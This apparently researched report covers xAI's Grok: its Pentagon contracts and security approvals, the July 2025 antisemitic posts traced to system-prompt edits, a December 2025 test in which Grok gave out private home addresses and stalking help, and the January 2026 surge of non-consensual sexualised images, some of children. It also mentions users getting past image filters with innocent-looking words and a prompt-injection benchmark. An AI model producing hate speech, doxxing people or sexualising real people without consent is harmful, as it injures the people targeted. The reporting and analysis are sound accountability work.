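# Grok's Admission to Pentagon Networks and the January 2026 Sexual Deepfake Scandal

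## Grok, the Pentagon's networks and the agreements of 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk co-founded and runs. The name also covers the family of large language models that powers the chatbot. xAI released Grok in November 2023, and Musk has promoted it as an alternative to rivals he regards as left-leaning. On 12 January 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced in a speech that Grok would join the networks of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). Governments in several countries were then acting against Grok because it had made sexualised images of real people without their consent. xAI had already held a Pentagon contract for almost six months, and three weeks before the announcement it had signed an agreement to make Grok available to the Pentagon's whole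 workforce.

In 2025 xAI was also the parent company of X, formerly Twitter, where Grok answers users in public. A user tags @grok in a short question under a post, such as "is this real?", and Grok replies with a post of its own, often under 450 characters, as Czopek explained in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Grok also has its own website and phone app, where people hold longer conversations with it that they expect to stay private. Hundreds of thousands of these chats nonetheless appeared in Google results in 2025, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a letter to Hegseth. Since March 2025 users have also been able to upload a photograph and ask Grok to alter it.

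All of these channels depend on a system prompt, a set of instructions that xAI places before the user's message. xAI can rewrite it without retraining the model. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". Grok for Government, the version that xAI sells to US agencies, is a separate product from the public chatbot on X, with its own settings and customers. But it uses the same family of models, so the public chatbot's behavior kept coming up in arguments about the government version.

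### How a commercial model reaches Pentagon staff

The Pentagon's buyer was its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which acquires AI tools and distributes them across the department. It can award contracts itself, without going through one of the armed services. The Pentagon has since placed the office under its research and development arm. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, criticized the change on the ground that it would signal to the military that AI was not ready for wide use.

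Most staff use commercial AI through GenAI.mil, an internal portal that the Pentagon opened on 9 December 2025. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, promised that three million employees, service members and contractors would have it on their desktops by the end of that week, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). On the first day, the portal offered only Google's Gemini for Government. The CDAO had contracts with four companies at the time, including xAI, so a contract did not by itself put a company on the portal. Michael said that other companies' models would follow and that the Pentagon would later make the tools available at higher levels of classification. The War Department (2025) said in its launch announcement that it had certified everything on GenAI.mil for Controlled Unclassified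 Information and Impact Level 5.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the security rules for cloud services that hold Pentagon data and sorts the data into numbered impact levels. Under DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), Impact Level 2 covers material that the Pentagon has cleared for public release and some other unclassified data of low sensitivity. Impact Level 4 covers Controlled Unclassified Information, material that is not secret but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers the same kind of information when its owner wants stronger protection, as well as unclassified data from national security systems. Secret information falls under Impact Level 6, and other rules govern material classified above Secret.

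Level 5 (IL5) and Level 6 (IL6) services run on different networks. Pentagon staff reach IL5 services through NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network, and IL6 services through SIPRNet, a separate network for secret communications. An IL5 approval therefore gives a model no access to secret material. A company that supplies an IL6 service must also dedicate an entire infrastructure to it, separate from its other systems.

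DISA's approval is called a "provisional authorization", and it covers one specific service, not a whole company. A firm that runs its software on another firm's approved cloud still needs its own authorization, and DISA can withdraw an authorization if the supplier stops meeting the conditions. The requirements are meant to protect data, and they include keeping customers' data apart, screening the supplier's personnel, testing for break-ins and reporting incidents. A chatbot could in principle meet them and still give false or hateful answers, so readers can infer little about a model's behavior from the label "IL5-certified".

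A company such as xAI can thus hold any of four different things, and people easily mistake one for another:

| What the company has | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A contract with the CDAO | The Pentagon can order work, up to a maximum sum | Whether it orders any, and who will use the model |
| An agreement to join GenAI.mil | The model will have a place on the portal | When staff can open it |
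| Authorization at IL5 | Staff may put sensitive but unclassified data into one specific service | Any use with secret information |
| Access to classified networks | The model may run where the Pentagon keeps secret information | Which tasks the military gives it |

xAI obtained the contract in July 2025 and the portal agreement in December.

### The Hitler posts and the contract of July 2025

The contract followed antisemitic replies that Grok posted on X. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". That weekend xAI changed the system prompt to tell Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok began posting the antisemitic replies on 8 July, claiming that people with surnames such as Steinberg kept appearing in extreme left-wing activism. When a user asked which twentieth-century historical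 figure could best deal with "the problem", Grok named Adolf Hitler. Asked a follow-up question, it described rounding people up, stripping them of rights and sending them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended the replies that evening and, according to PBS, said on 9 July that it was taking the posts down.

xAI gave its explanation late on the following Friday. An update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had, by the company's account, brought a set of discarded instructions back into use, and they stayed live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduced the lines that xAI's engineers blamed after removing instructions one at a time to see which mattered. One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend the politically correct. Another told it to pick up the tone and context of a post and reflect them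 in its reply. A third asked it to answer like a human and stay engaging. Together, xAI said, these led Grok to carry on whatever was already in a thread, hate speech included, instead of refusing. Musk had put it more briefly on 9 July: Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

Journalists gave a slightly different account. Czopek and others connected the posts with the prompt change of the holiday weekend, which is not among the lines that xAI singled out, although its wording is close to the first of them. The outside evidence does not settle which text caused the posts, but on either account a few sentences were enough, and xAI had added them itself. It was not the first such case that year. In February an xAI employee had added an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide"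 in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and promised that employees would no longer be able to change it without review. The Hitler posts came less than two months later. For a government customer, this record of sudden changes in behaviour was arguably a more practical worry than any single post.

On 14 July, six days after the posts, the CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon could spend up to that amount under each contract but did not commit to any particular sum. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps toward a goal instead of answering one question at a time. Doug Matty, then head of the CDAO, expected uses in warfighting, intelligence and the department's business systems.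 DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI had received the first contract of the series on 17 June, almost a month before the other three companies received theirs.

xAI used the day to launch a whole government business. It called the new range "Grok For Government", a name that survives in the report by Axios, *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*; the company's own announcement now reads "xAI For Government". In it, xAI (2025) offered custom models for national security customers and engineers with security clearances, and said that its models would "soon" be available in classified settings. None of that was part of what the CDAO had announced, and a supplier's forecast about classified work is a different thing from permission to do it.

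In *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, published in Fortune, Mathews (2025) noted that the award came a week after the Hitler posts and followed Musk's months at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which had boasted of cancelling government contracts. Katie Miller, who had worked with Musk in the administration before joining xAI, was promoting Grok as the "only truth-seeking AI available to the US Government". The Defense Department told Mathews that it was excited to work with the companies it had chosen.

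It is unclear whether anyone at the Pentagon tested Grok before the award. DefenseScoop asked the CDAO several questions about how it had checked that the four companies' models were safe for military use, and judged that the office was not being fully transparent in its answers. The doubt applied to all four companies, but most strongly to xAI, because the CDAO announced its award within days of a public failure and did not mention the failure.

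### The dispute over how xAI got the contract

On 22 July 2025 NBC News published an interview with Glenn Parham, a former technical lead for AI at the Pentagon's CDAO, who said that xAI had been a late addition to the group. *Elon Musk's xAI Wins Classified Pentagon Access*, an article in The Deep Dive, recounted that the programme dated back to the Biden administration and that Parham said nobody had held discussions with X or xAI before he left in March 2025. NBC also quoted a former Pentagon contracting official, who said that the award "came out of nowhere". Later accounts disagree about who said that xAI lacked the reputation or track record that usually leads to such contracts. The Deep Dive attributes the remark to the same official, while Warren's office attributes it to unnamed analysts.

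Parham's testimony is good evidence about timing, because he worked in the office that made the awards and spoke under his own name, but it doesn't cover the four months between his departure in March and the announcement. In February xAI had released Grok 3, the model with which it claimed to have caught up with OpenAI, so the CDAO may simply have added a company that had newly become a serious candidate. The late entry looked suspicious because Musk was working inside the government that spring, with access to information about other contractors. However, he and Trump fell out publicly in June, and Trump threatened to cancel all of Musk's government contracts, which makes a simple favour from the White House in July less plausible. No public evidence shows who proposed xAI, or when.

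Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts and a long-standing critic of Musk, questioned the Pentagon's $200 million contract with xAI in a letter to Hegseth on 10 September. She relied on reports that xAI had been a "late-in-the-game addition", as Field described in *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* for The Verge. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), the press release that accompanied the letter, presents two groups of objections, which rest on different kinds of evidence.

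One set concerned the product. Warren cited the antisemitic posts, Grok's errors about historical events and natural disasters, and reports that it would give advice on murder and terrorism. She granted that every chatbot makes mistakes, but argued that Grok was a special case because Musk had asked X users to help train it. Musk had done so in June, asking for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". The replies that Czopek collected included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that Covid-19 vaccines had killed millions of people.

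The other set concerned Musk. Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with him while he was a government employee, and whether it had gone through the DOGE review that other contracts faced. She warned that he might use the work to gather data about national security or his competitors, and that the Pentagon might later find it hard to switch suppliers. Her argument rested largely on the lack of any sign that the contract limited what Musk could collect, but neither she nor other outsiders could confirm that it didn't. According to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*, the Pentagon had posted no public contracting records for any of the four deals and had acknowledged no work under them.

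Warren asked for details by 24 September, including xAI's scope of work, the Pentagon's plans for using Grok, and the name of whoever would be accountable if it caused an operational or security failure. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop only that, for letters from Congress, "the department responds directly to the author". Warren called the xAI contract "uniquely troubling" and wrote no similar letters about Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Some of her concerns applied only to xAI, but the missing records and the danger of depending on one supplier, among others, would have applied to any of the four companies.

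### The civilian agencies hesitate, then buy for 42 cents

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the whole federal government, moved more slowly on Grok than the Pentagon did. xAI had announced on 14 July that agencies could buy Grok through the GSA's schedule, a catalogue of suppliers with pre-negotiated terms. That summer the GSA was also making "OneGov" deals, in which AI companies offered their models to every agency at a token price, and building USAi, a platform where agencies could try models. When USAi opened in mid-August, Grok was not on it, and xAI had no OneGov deal. FedScoop reported in *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* that the reseller Carahsoft had also removed xAI's federal listing from its website.

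Wired reported the same week that xAI had been in line for a deal like those of OpenAI and Anthropic until Grok's antisemitic posts, and that two people with knowledge of the talks believed the posts had ended the deal. FedScoop found evidence consistent with a planned deal. A source confirmed that the GSA and xAI met on 4 June, and a service agreement on Carahsoft's website was marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25", twelve days before the Hitler posts. The claim that the posts ended the deal rests on what the two anonymous people believed. Futurism rightly added "if confirmed" when it called the report striking, and the GSA did not confirm it. The agency said that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination", and its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, had already said that a safety team would evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 before a safety board considered them.

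The GSA (2025) announced the deal on 25 September, one day after Warren's deadline to the Pentagon. Any federal agency could have Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for $0.42 over 18 months, the longest term of any OneGov AI agreement up to then, and the offer would stay open until March 2027. xAI would also provide engineers and training. The price was too low to matter much to either side. OpenAI and Anthropic were charging each agency $1 a year, and Google, Microsoft and Meta had agreed to less than a dollar. Josh Gruenbaum, the GSA's head of acquisition, told the Wall Street Journal that he wanted "strong competition and market tension" between the models. Fortune (2025) quoted his remark and suggested that the deal might also signal a thaw between Musk and Trump.

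The politics had changed since August, and the GSA had also tested Grok. An agency official described the tests in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025). The safety team, with data scientists from the agency's data office, tried to reproduce the July behaviour in Grok 3 and Grok 4, looked for systematic bias and searched for the root cause. The data office then decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines, and the GSA said it would keep monitoring. This account is more detailed than anything the CDAO was willing to give in July, but it comes from an unnamed official and includes no figures. Trying to reproduce an old fault also cannot rule out a new one after the next change to the prompt. More than 30 advocacy organisations remained unconvinced. They had written to the White House budget office, arguing that buying Grok contradicted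 the administration's own policy against "ideological bias" in AI.

The 42-cent deal offered agencies only an "upgrade path" to other subscriptions that would meet the Pentagon's impact levels. Military offices could not use the 42-cent version with controlled information, and xAI needed a separate arrangement with the Pentagon to bring Grok onto its systems for sensitive data.

### The agreement of 22 December 2025

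The xAI agreement came 13 days after GenAI.mil opened with Gemini alone. The War Department said in its release that it had "officially entered into an agreement with xAI" to add Grok models to the portal, and it aimed to deploy them first in early 2026. All of its roughly three million military and civilian personnel would then be able to use Grok at IL5, with Controlled Unclassified Information, in their daily work. xAI's own statement, *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), is dated 22 December.

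The two statements differ slightly on how far the security approval had progressed. The Pentagon wrote of "newly IL5-certified capabilities", which suggests the certification was complete. xAI wrote of what staff could do "when made generally available at IL5", which implies the service was not yet available. Both could be true if the service had passed its assessment but nobody had switched it on. No one could open Grok on the portal at the end of December. The early 2026 target slipped, and Grok for Government went live there only in August 2026, alongside a version of ChatGPT, as Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

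xAI also described a second partnership that the Pentagon's release did not mention. Under it, the company would supply a family of models adapted for government "to support classified operational workloads". This was the promise of July again, in firmer language, but still without a date or a named network. The agreement that both sides announced covered GenAI.mil at IL5 and therefore stopped short of secret information.

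Its most distinctive term was live data from X. Users would receive "real-time global insights" from the platform, and the Pentagon expected these to give its personnel "a decisive information advantage". Gemini could already check its answers against Google Search on GenAI.mil. The attraction of X is speed, since people often post about an event before anyone has written a report on it, but the posts are unverified. In July xAI had blamed the Hitler episode on code that left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The government version would not necessarily share that fault, but neither the Pentagon nor xAI explained in December how they would filter the posts, or how staff would tell a confirmed report from a rumour.

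The announcement came three days before Christmas, and 21 days before Hegseth's speech of 12 January 2026.

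## December 2025: Grok gives out private home addresses

In the first week of December 2025, a few weeks before the Pentagon and xAI announced their 22 December agreement, the technology news site Futurism reported that Grok would give the home addresses of private people to anyone who asked. Disclosing such details without a person's agreement is known as doxxing. Grok had found the addresses on the open web, so the episode is only limited evidence about how safe a military customer's own data would be.

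### The Portnoy reply

Futurism's reporting began with a public reply that Grok posted on X on 29 November. Dave Portnoy, the founder of the sports media company Barstool Sports, had posted a photograph of the front lawn of his Florida home, which someone had vandalised as part of his feud with a college football coach. The photograph showed an unusual mailbox but no address. Another user who liked the mailbox tagged Grok and asked where the place was, and Grok answered with Portnoy's name and a street address. The reply was still up, with more than 1.3 million views by X's count, when Wilkins described it in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address*.

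Grok could probably have found the address from Portnoy's name without recognising the house, since his post called it his home. Wilkins checked the address on Google Street View and saw what seemed to be the same yard, and the Wall Street Journal had already reported which town Portnoy's new house was in. Portnoy did not respond to Futurism, so the match is likely but unconfirmed. If Grok had the wrong house, it gave a very large audience a stranger's address and presented it as a celebrity's.

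### The test with 33 names

Portnoy is famous, and newspapers write about famous people's houses. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, by Dupré, describes how Futurism tested Grok with the names of people who are not public figures. The reporters entered 33 names into the free web version, with prompts as short as a name and the word "address".

Ten queries immediately returned a correct, current home address. Seven returned an address where the person had once lived, and four a correct work address. In about a dozen others, Grok gave details of different people, often as a list of similar names with addresses, and asked for more information to refine the search. It refused outright once. These counts add up to 34, one more than the number of names, so either the categories overlap or the figures are approximate. One of Dupré's examples could fit two categories,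 because a list of people with similar names also contained the current address of the person the reporters were looking for.

Grok often supplied more than the reporters had asked for. One query, containing only a first name, a last name and "address", returned the person's current and previous home addresses, workplace, email address and phone number. Another also returned the names of relatives, including several of the person's children. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similarly simple requests, citing privacy.

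Grok refused only one of 33 attempts, so it is hard to believe that any working safeguard covered these prompts. The share of correct current addresses, about 30 percent, is much less certain than the finding about refusals. Dupré does not explain how the reporters chose the names, and they could mark an answer as correct only if they knew the true address or could check it, which may have tilted the sample towards people who are easy to find. She also gives no counts for the other three chatbots.

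Later that week Dupré published a follow-up, *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*. The reporters had asked Grok about following and approaching particular people, and it gave them practical help. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI resisted the same prompts. Dupré noted that other chatbots can also help stalkers, citing a case that week in which the Justice Department alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a stalker.

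### What xAI's own rules covered

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's safeguards and safety test results. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated in August, describes "model-based filters" that reject harmful requests, and gives biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material as examples of what they block. Dupré quoted this passage and observed that it did not list requests for personal information. xAI's newer *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published on 17 November, about two weeks before the test, has no privacy category either. It describes a policy of refusing requests with "a clear intent to violate the law" while avoiding needless refusals of sensitive or controversial ones.

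That policy partly explains the results. An old friend, a process server and a stalker might all type a name followed by the word "address", so a model that checks the wording for criminal purpose will find none. To block such requests, a developer has to make private addresses off limits to everyone.

xAI's published scores could not have exposed the gap. The company tests refusals with several thousand harmful prompts, which for Grok 4 it wrote to show clear criminal intent. Grok 4 answered almost none of them, and Grok 4.1 answered 5 or 7 percent, depending on the configuration. (The newer figures are not necessarily a decline, because xAI discovered that it had run the earlier test only in English.) A model could do very well on this test and still comply with nearly every request for an address. But missing intent cannot be the whole explanation, because some prompts in the follow-up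 mentioned stalking openly and Grok still helped.

xAI did have rules against doxxing, but they applied to the user. Dupré noted that the terms of service prohibited "violating a person's privacy". xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect in January of that year, was more specific and named both stalking and doxing. The penalty for breaking it was the suspension or loss of an account. A later version of the contract, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), makes users responsible for what Grok produces as well as for what they type. Under rules like these, a person who asks for an address in order to harass someone is in breach, while nothing obliges xAI to make Grok withhold it. The 2026 terms also exclude Grok on X, where X's own terms apply, so a public reply like the one about Portnoy's house would fall outside them.

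### The defence that the data was already public

Dupré raised the obvious defence that Grok was only sifting through information already available online. Data brokers collect and sell personal data. Some run people-search sites, which copy public records such as property and court files, link them to a named person and sell the result, often for a few dollars or less. Such databases generally do not violate US federal privacy law. Sherman (2026) pointed out in *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, that Futurism's screenshots showed a data broker credited as the source of at least some of the addresses. Grok had therefore most likely found those addresses by searching the web, as any user could have done.

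The same defence also has a historical version. In the twentieth century, every American city handed out a book listing the names, addresses and phone numbers of nearly everyone who lived there. Novak (2026) recalled in the Gizmodo article *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* that people found this entirely normal.

Sherman argues that gathering and digitising public records changes the risk even when each record was already public. To find someone's address in a paper file, a stalker had to know roughly where the person lived, go to a government building, follow the procedure and perhaps wait. A phone book also required knowing roughly where the person lived, since it covered one city. With a people-search site, a name and an approximate age are often enough, from anywhere in the country. Sherman writes that abusers have used such sites for decades to find, assault and even murder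 people, most often women, and that attackers have more recently used them to locate public officials.

Grok removed some of the remaining work. Dupré argued that people-search sites are crowded and hard to read, whereas Grok compared their entries with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records and presented the result with confidence. This may make little difference to a determined stalker with a few dollars, but it matters more for someone acting on impulse, who might have given up at the first paywall or page of people with the same name. The defence also doesn't address the dozen mistaken answers. Those addresses may have been public, but Grok gave them out in response to searches for somebody else.

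Grok does differ from other chatbots, but by less than Futurism's test suggests. In January 2026 Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide "someone's home address", and all four refused. He named no one, so his question was easier to refuse than Futurism's. When he asked two of them where else he could look, Gemini named people-search sites. ChatGPT at first described only the types of source, but named ten data brokers when he asked for them. Sherman mainly blames the brokers, and wants chatbot companies to stop making the brokers' data easier to use. He does not expect those companies to support limits on scraping public records, because they depend on scraping to train their models.

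### No announced fix, and little retesting

xAI did not reply to Futurism about the addresses, and had not replied about stalking when the follow-up appeared. The company seems never to have explained the results in public or announced a fix. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, the refusal policy is still to decline requests with a clear intent to break the law "without over-refusing". Its current rules for users, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since August under the name xAI took after becoming part of SpaceX, still forbid stalking and doxing.

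In February 2026 Grok also publicly gave the legal name and birthdate of the adult performer Siri Dahl without being asked for them, according to a press report summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*. Dahl said that she had worked to keep both private, and that accounts impersonating her under her legal name appeared afterwards. The data-broker defence is weaker here, since she had kept that name separate from her public identity.

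Nobody appears to have repeated the test with 33 names. In May, Novak asked several chatbots for his own phone number. This time Grok refused, even when he pleaded that it was a matter of life and death, and it was the only one to recognize that he was asking about himself. ChatGPT gave him an old number and an old address, apparently from a records request he had filed with a government agency in 2016. Grok may have improved, but Novak tried only one name, a journalist's, and asked for a phone number rather than an address.

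By then researchers were treating the problem as industry-wide. *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab, 2026) notes that Yael Eiger and two colleagues are studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information. It shares its title with an MIT Technology Review article on the problem, which described an Israeli software developer who received customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number.

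### Finding public data and leaking confidential data

The people in Futurism's test need not have used Grok, and the data came from outside xAI, so some of the first coverage was wrong to describe the December episode as a leak. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents and labels them automatically. Its entry *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* lists reports from 5 December onwards, mostly in Spanish, including one whose headline said Grok was leaking sensitive information about its users.

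xAI's products have also exposed information that users had entrusted to them. The private chats that turned up in Google results in 2025 came from a share button, which created a web link for each conversation. Grok's website published the links automatically and left them open to search engines, apparently without users' knowledge, as Fortune (2025) reported. In November 2026 a flaw in Grok Build, the company's coding agent, let sensitive data escape from thousands of users and from the company itself, according to Dent (2026), in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*. A leak from a Pentagon system would resemble these two failures much more than it would resemble the address searches.

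Futurism's reporters tested whether the public Grok chatbot would withhold information it could already reach. They did not give it any secrets or try to extract anyone else's. How well a closed government system protects its data depends on other things, such as which files the model can open, who can see its answers and how the supplier separates customers' data. Testing that would require placing confidential material within the model's reach and then trying to extract it.

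xAI has published results from one test of roughly this type. In AgentDojo, a public benchmark, a model works through a task with tools such as email while hidden instructions try to divert it, for example into sending private data to an outsider. The attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time against the version of Grok 4 that xAI sells to developers, and 5 or 1 percent of the time against Grok 4.1, depending on the configuration. Those rates are low, but the Pentagon planned to give its users live material from X, where anyone can write a post with instructions hidden in it.

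Critics later used Grok's record to argue against the Pentagon deployment. The address test supports concerns about misuse by authorised staff more than concerns about leaks. If Grok for Government had web access and refused as rarely as the public chatbot did, an employee could find a former partner's new address with a three-word prompt. Futurism tested only the free public version, so its results cannot show whether the government version would have answered.

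## Late December 2025 to January 2026: Grok makes sexualised images of real people

Within a month of Futurism's address test, X users were asking Grok in large numbers to undress people in photographs. Grok made the images and posted them publicly, often directly beneath the original photograph. Most of the people in them were women, and some were children. Estimates for the first days of the surge range from 1.8 million to about three million images, depending on what the researchers counted.

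### How a reply produced an image

A user only had to reply to someone else's photograph, tag @grok and add a short instruction such as "put her in a bikini". Grok then edited the photograph and posted the result publicly in the same thread. Software that undresses people in photographs had existed for years, but Reuters noted in *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) that people mostly had to look for it on niche websites or Telegram channels, and that it usually took some effort or money.

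In *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA*, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) examined whether the two companies had broken Canadian privacy law and described three ways to reach Grok's image tools. People could tag the public @Grok account, chat with Grok inside X, or use Grok's separate website and app. Only the @Grok account published its pictures by default. Pictures made the other two ways stayed private unless the user shared a link, so most of what outsiders know about the number of images concerns @Grok.

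For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image, and about 95 percent were replies. In nearly all the replies, the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. The reply figures include ordinary questions as well as image requests, but they suggest that the person who posted a photograph was rarely the one who asked Grok to change it.

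### From May 2025 to New Year's Eve

xAI built up the feature in stages. The @Grok account could generate images from March 2025 and edit them about a month later, and by May users were getting it to replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie. In July xAI introduced a new image model, Grok Imagine, which kept the face in an edited picture closer to the original. In August it added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's website. That month a group of organisations warned xAI in a letter that it was one small step from "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes", meaning realistic fake images of real people. Tyler Johnston, whose AI watchdog group The Midas Project signed the letter, told Reuters that this was "basically what's played out".

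On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures across X, including other people's. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from @Grok in the nine days before 31 December, a period that includes the button's first week. They counted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. This timing suggests that the button does not explain the increase well. The button also sent users to Grok's own website, and they then had to post the picture on X themselves.

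The Times dated the surge in interest to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. His post probably did a lot to spread the craze. But requests to undress people had been increasing throughout December, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), so the daily totals don't show how much of the later rise his post caused. CNN reported, as the news site Indicator noted, that the surge also followed a meeting at which Musk had expressed frustration about limits on Grok's image and video tools. The timing suggests that someone may have loosened a filter, but it doesn't prove it.

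X and xAI told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had bypassed the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". Some users may well have done so, but AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests also worked, and Reuters saw Grok comply with several blunt ones.

xAI had also not examined the public @Grok account separately in its privacy assessment, because it considered the account just another route to existing features. The assessment rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. The Commissioner replied that posting a picture in a public thread does a different kind of harm from showing it to one user, and that xAI had never considered what would happen if many people made such requests.

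### Two women's accounts

Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph her fiancé had taken of her on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw notifications that users were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She told Reuters she thought little of it because she assumed the chatbot would refuse. Soon nearly naked pictures of her were circulating on X, and when she protested there, copycats asked Grok for more explicit ones. She described feeling "shame for a body that is not even mine".

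Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, reported sexualised images of herself to X. X removed some but told her that others broke no rules, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*. One of the images showed her at 14. She sued xAI on 15 January.

### Counting the images

The companies have supplied almost no numbers. X told the Commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, and xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a similar breakdown for its website and app. The other figures come from outsiders who collected @Grok's public posts. Besides Reuters and Bouchaud, the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted images over a full day, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) published her result.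 On 22 January the Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, released estimates for the whole surge. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes how the CCDH reached its figure.

| Who counted | Period | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | Public requests to put people in bikinis | 102 requests |
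| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images from @Grok | 53 percent with people in minimal attire; 2 percent with people who looked 18 or younger |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Images from @Grok | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 4.4 million images from @Grok | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
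| CCDH, in Engadget | 29 December to about 8 January | 20,000 images out of 4.6 million | About 3 million sexualised images, some 23,000 of them of children |

The Reuters figure is a count of requests. Grok fully complied with at least 21 and partly with seven more, so a little over a quarter are known to have produced an altered picture. The reporters looked at a single period around midday on the US east coast, and most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes. The count shows that the practice was common that Friday, but it is a poor basis for estimating an hourly or daily rate. Reuters said it could not determine the full scale.

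Bouchaud collected images without selecting for content and used a Google model to identify whether each one showed a person, how old the person looked and what the person was wearing. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions for clothing. The 2 percent figure includes people who looked exactly 18 and covers everyone in that age group, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud reviewed these pictures by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, about 0.15 percent of the sample. Bouchaud does not claim that the report is exhaustive, and a model that estimates age from a picture will sometimes be wrong about people who look close to 18.

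Oh's count covers a whole day, which avoids the problem of sampling an unusual ten minutes, but that day fell in the middle of the surge. TechSpot reported that the other leading websites for such images together averaged 79 an hour.

The Times took its total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The newspaper then ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and another to find sexual content, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The newspaper called its 41 percent figure conservative.

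The CCDH drew a random sample and had an OpenAI model classify it. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) gives the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed images and false alarms, as 95 percent. According to The Decoder, 12,995 images in the sample were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children. The researchers checked the images of children by hand. The overall estimate is statistically firm because it rests on thousands of images, but the figure of 23,000 images of children is extrapolated from 101. Allowing for chance alone, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X.

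Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech, and an appeal was pending after a court dismissed the case. That history makes a second count useful, and the Times made one. Both counts started from nearly the same total number of images and differed mainly in what they included. The Times counted only women, while the CCDH also counted men and children, and treated anyone in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing as sexualised. In Bouchaud's data, 81 percent of the images with minimal attire showed people who appeared to be women. That is about 43 percent of the whole sample, which is close to the Times's figure.

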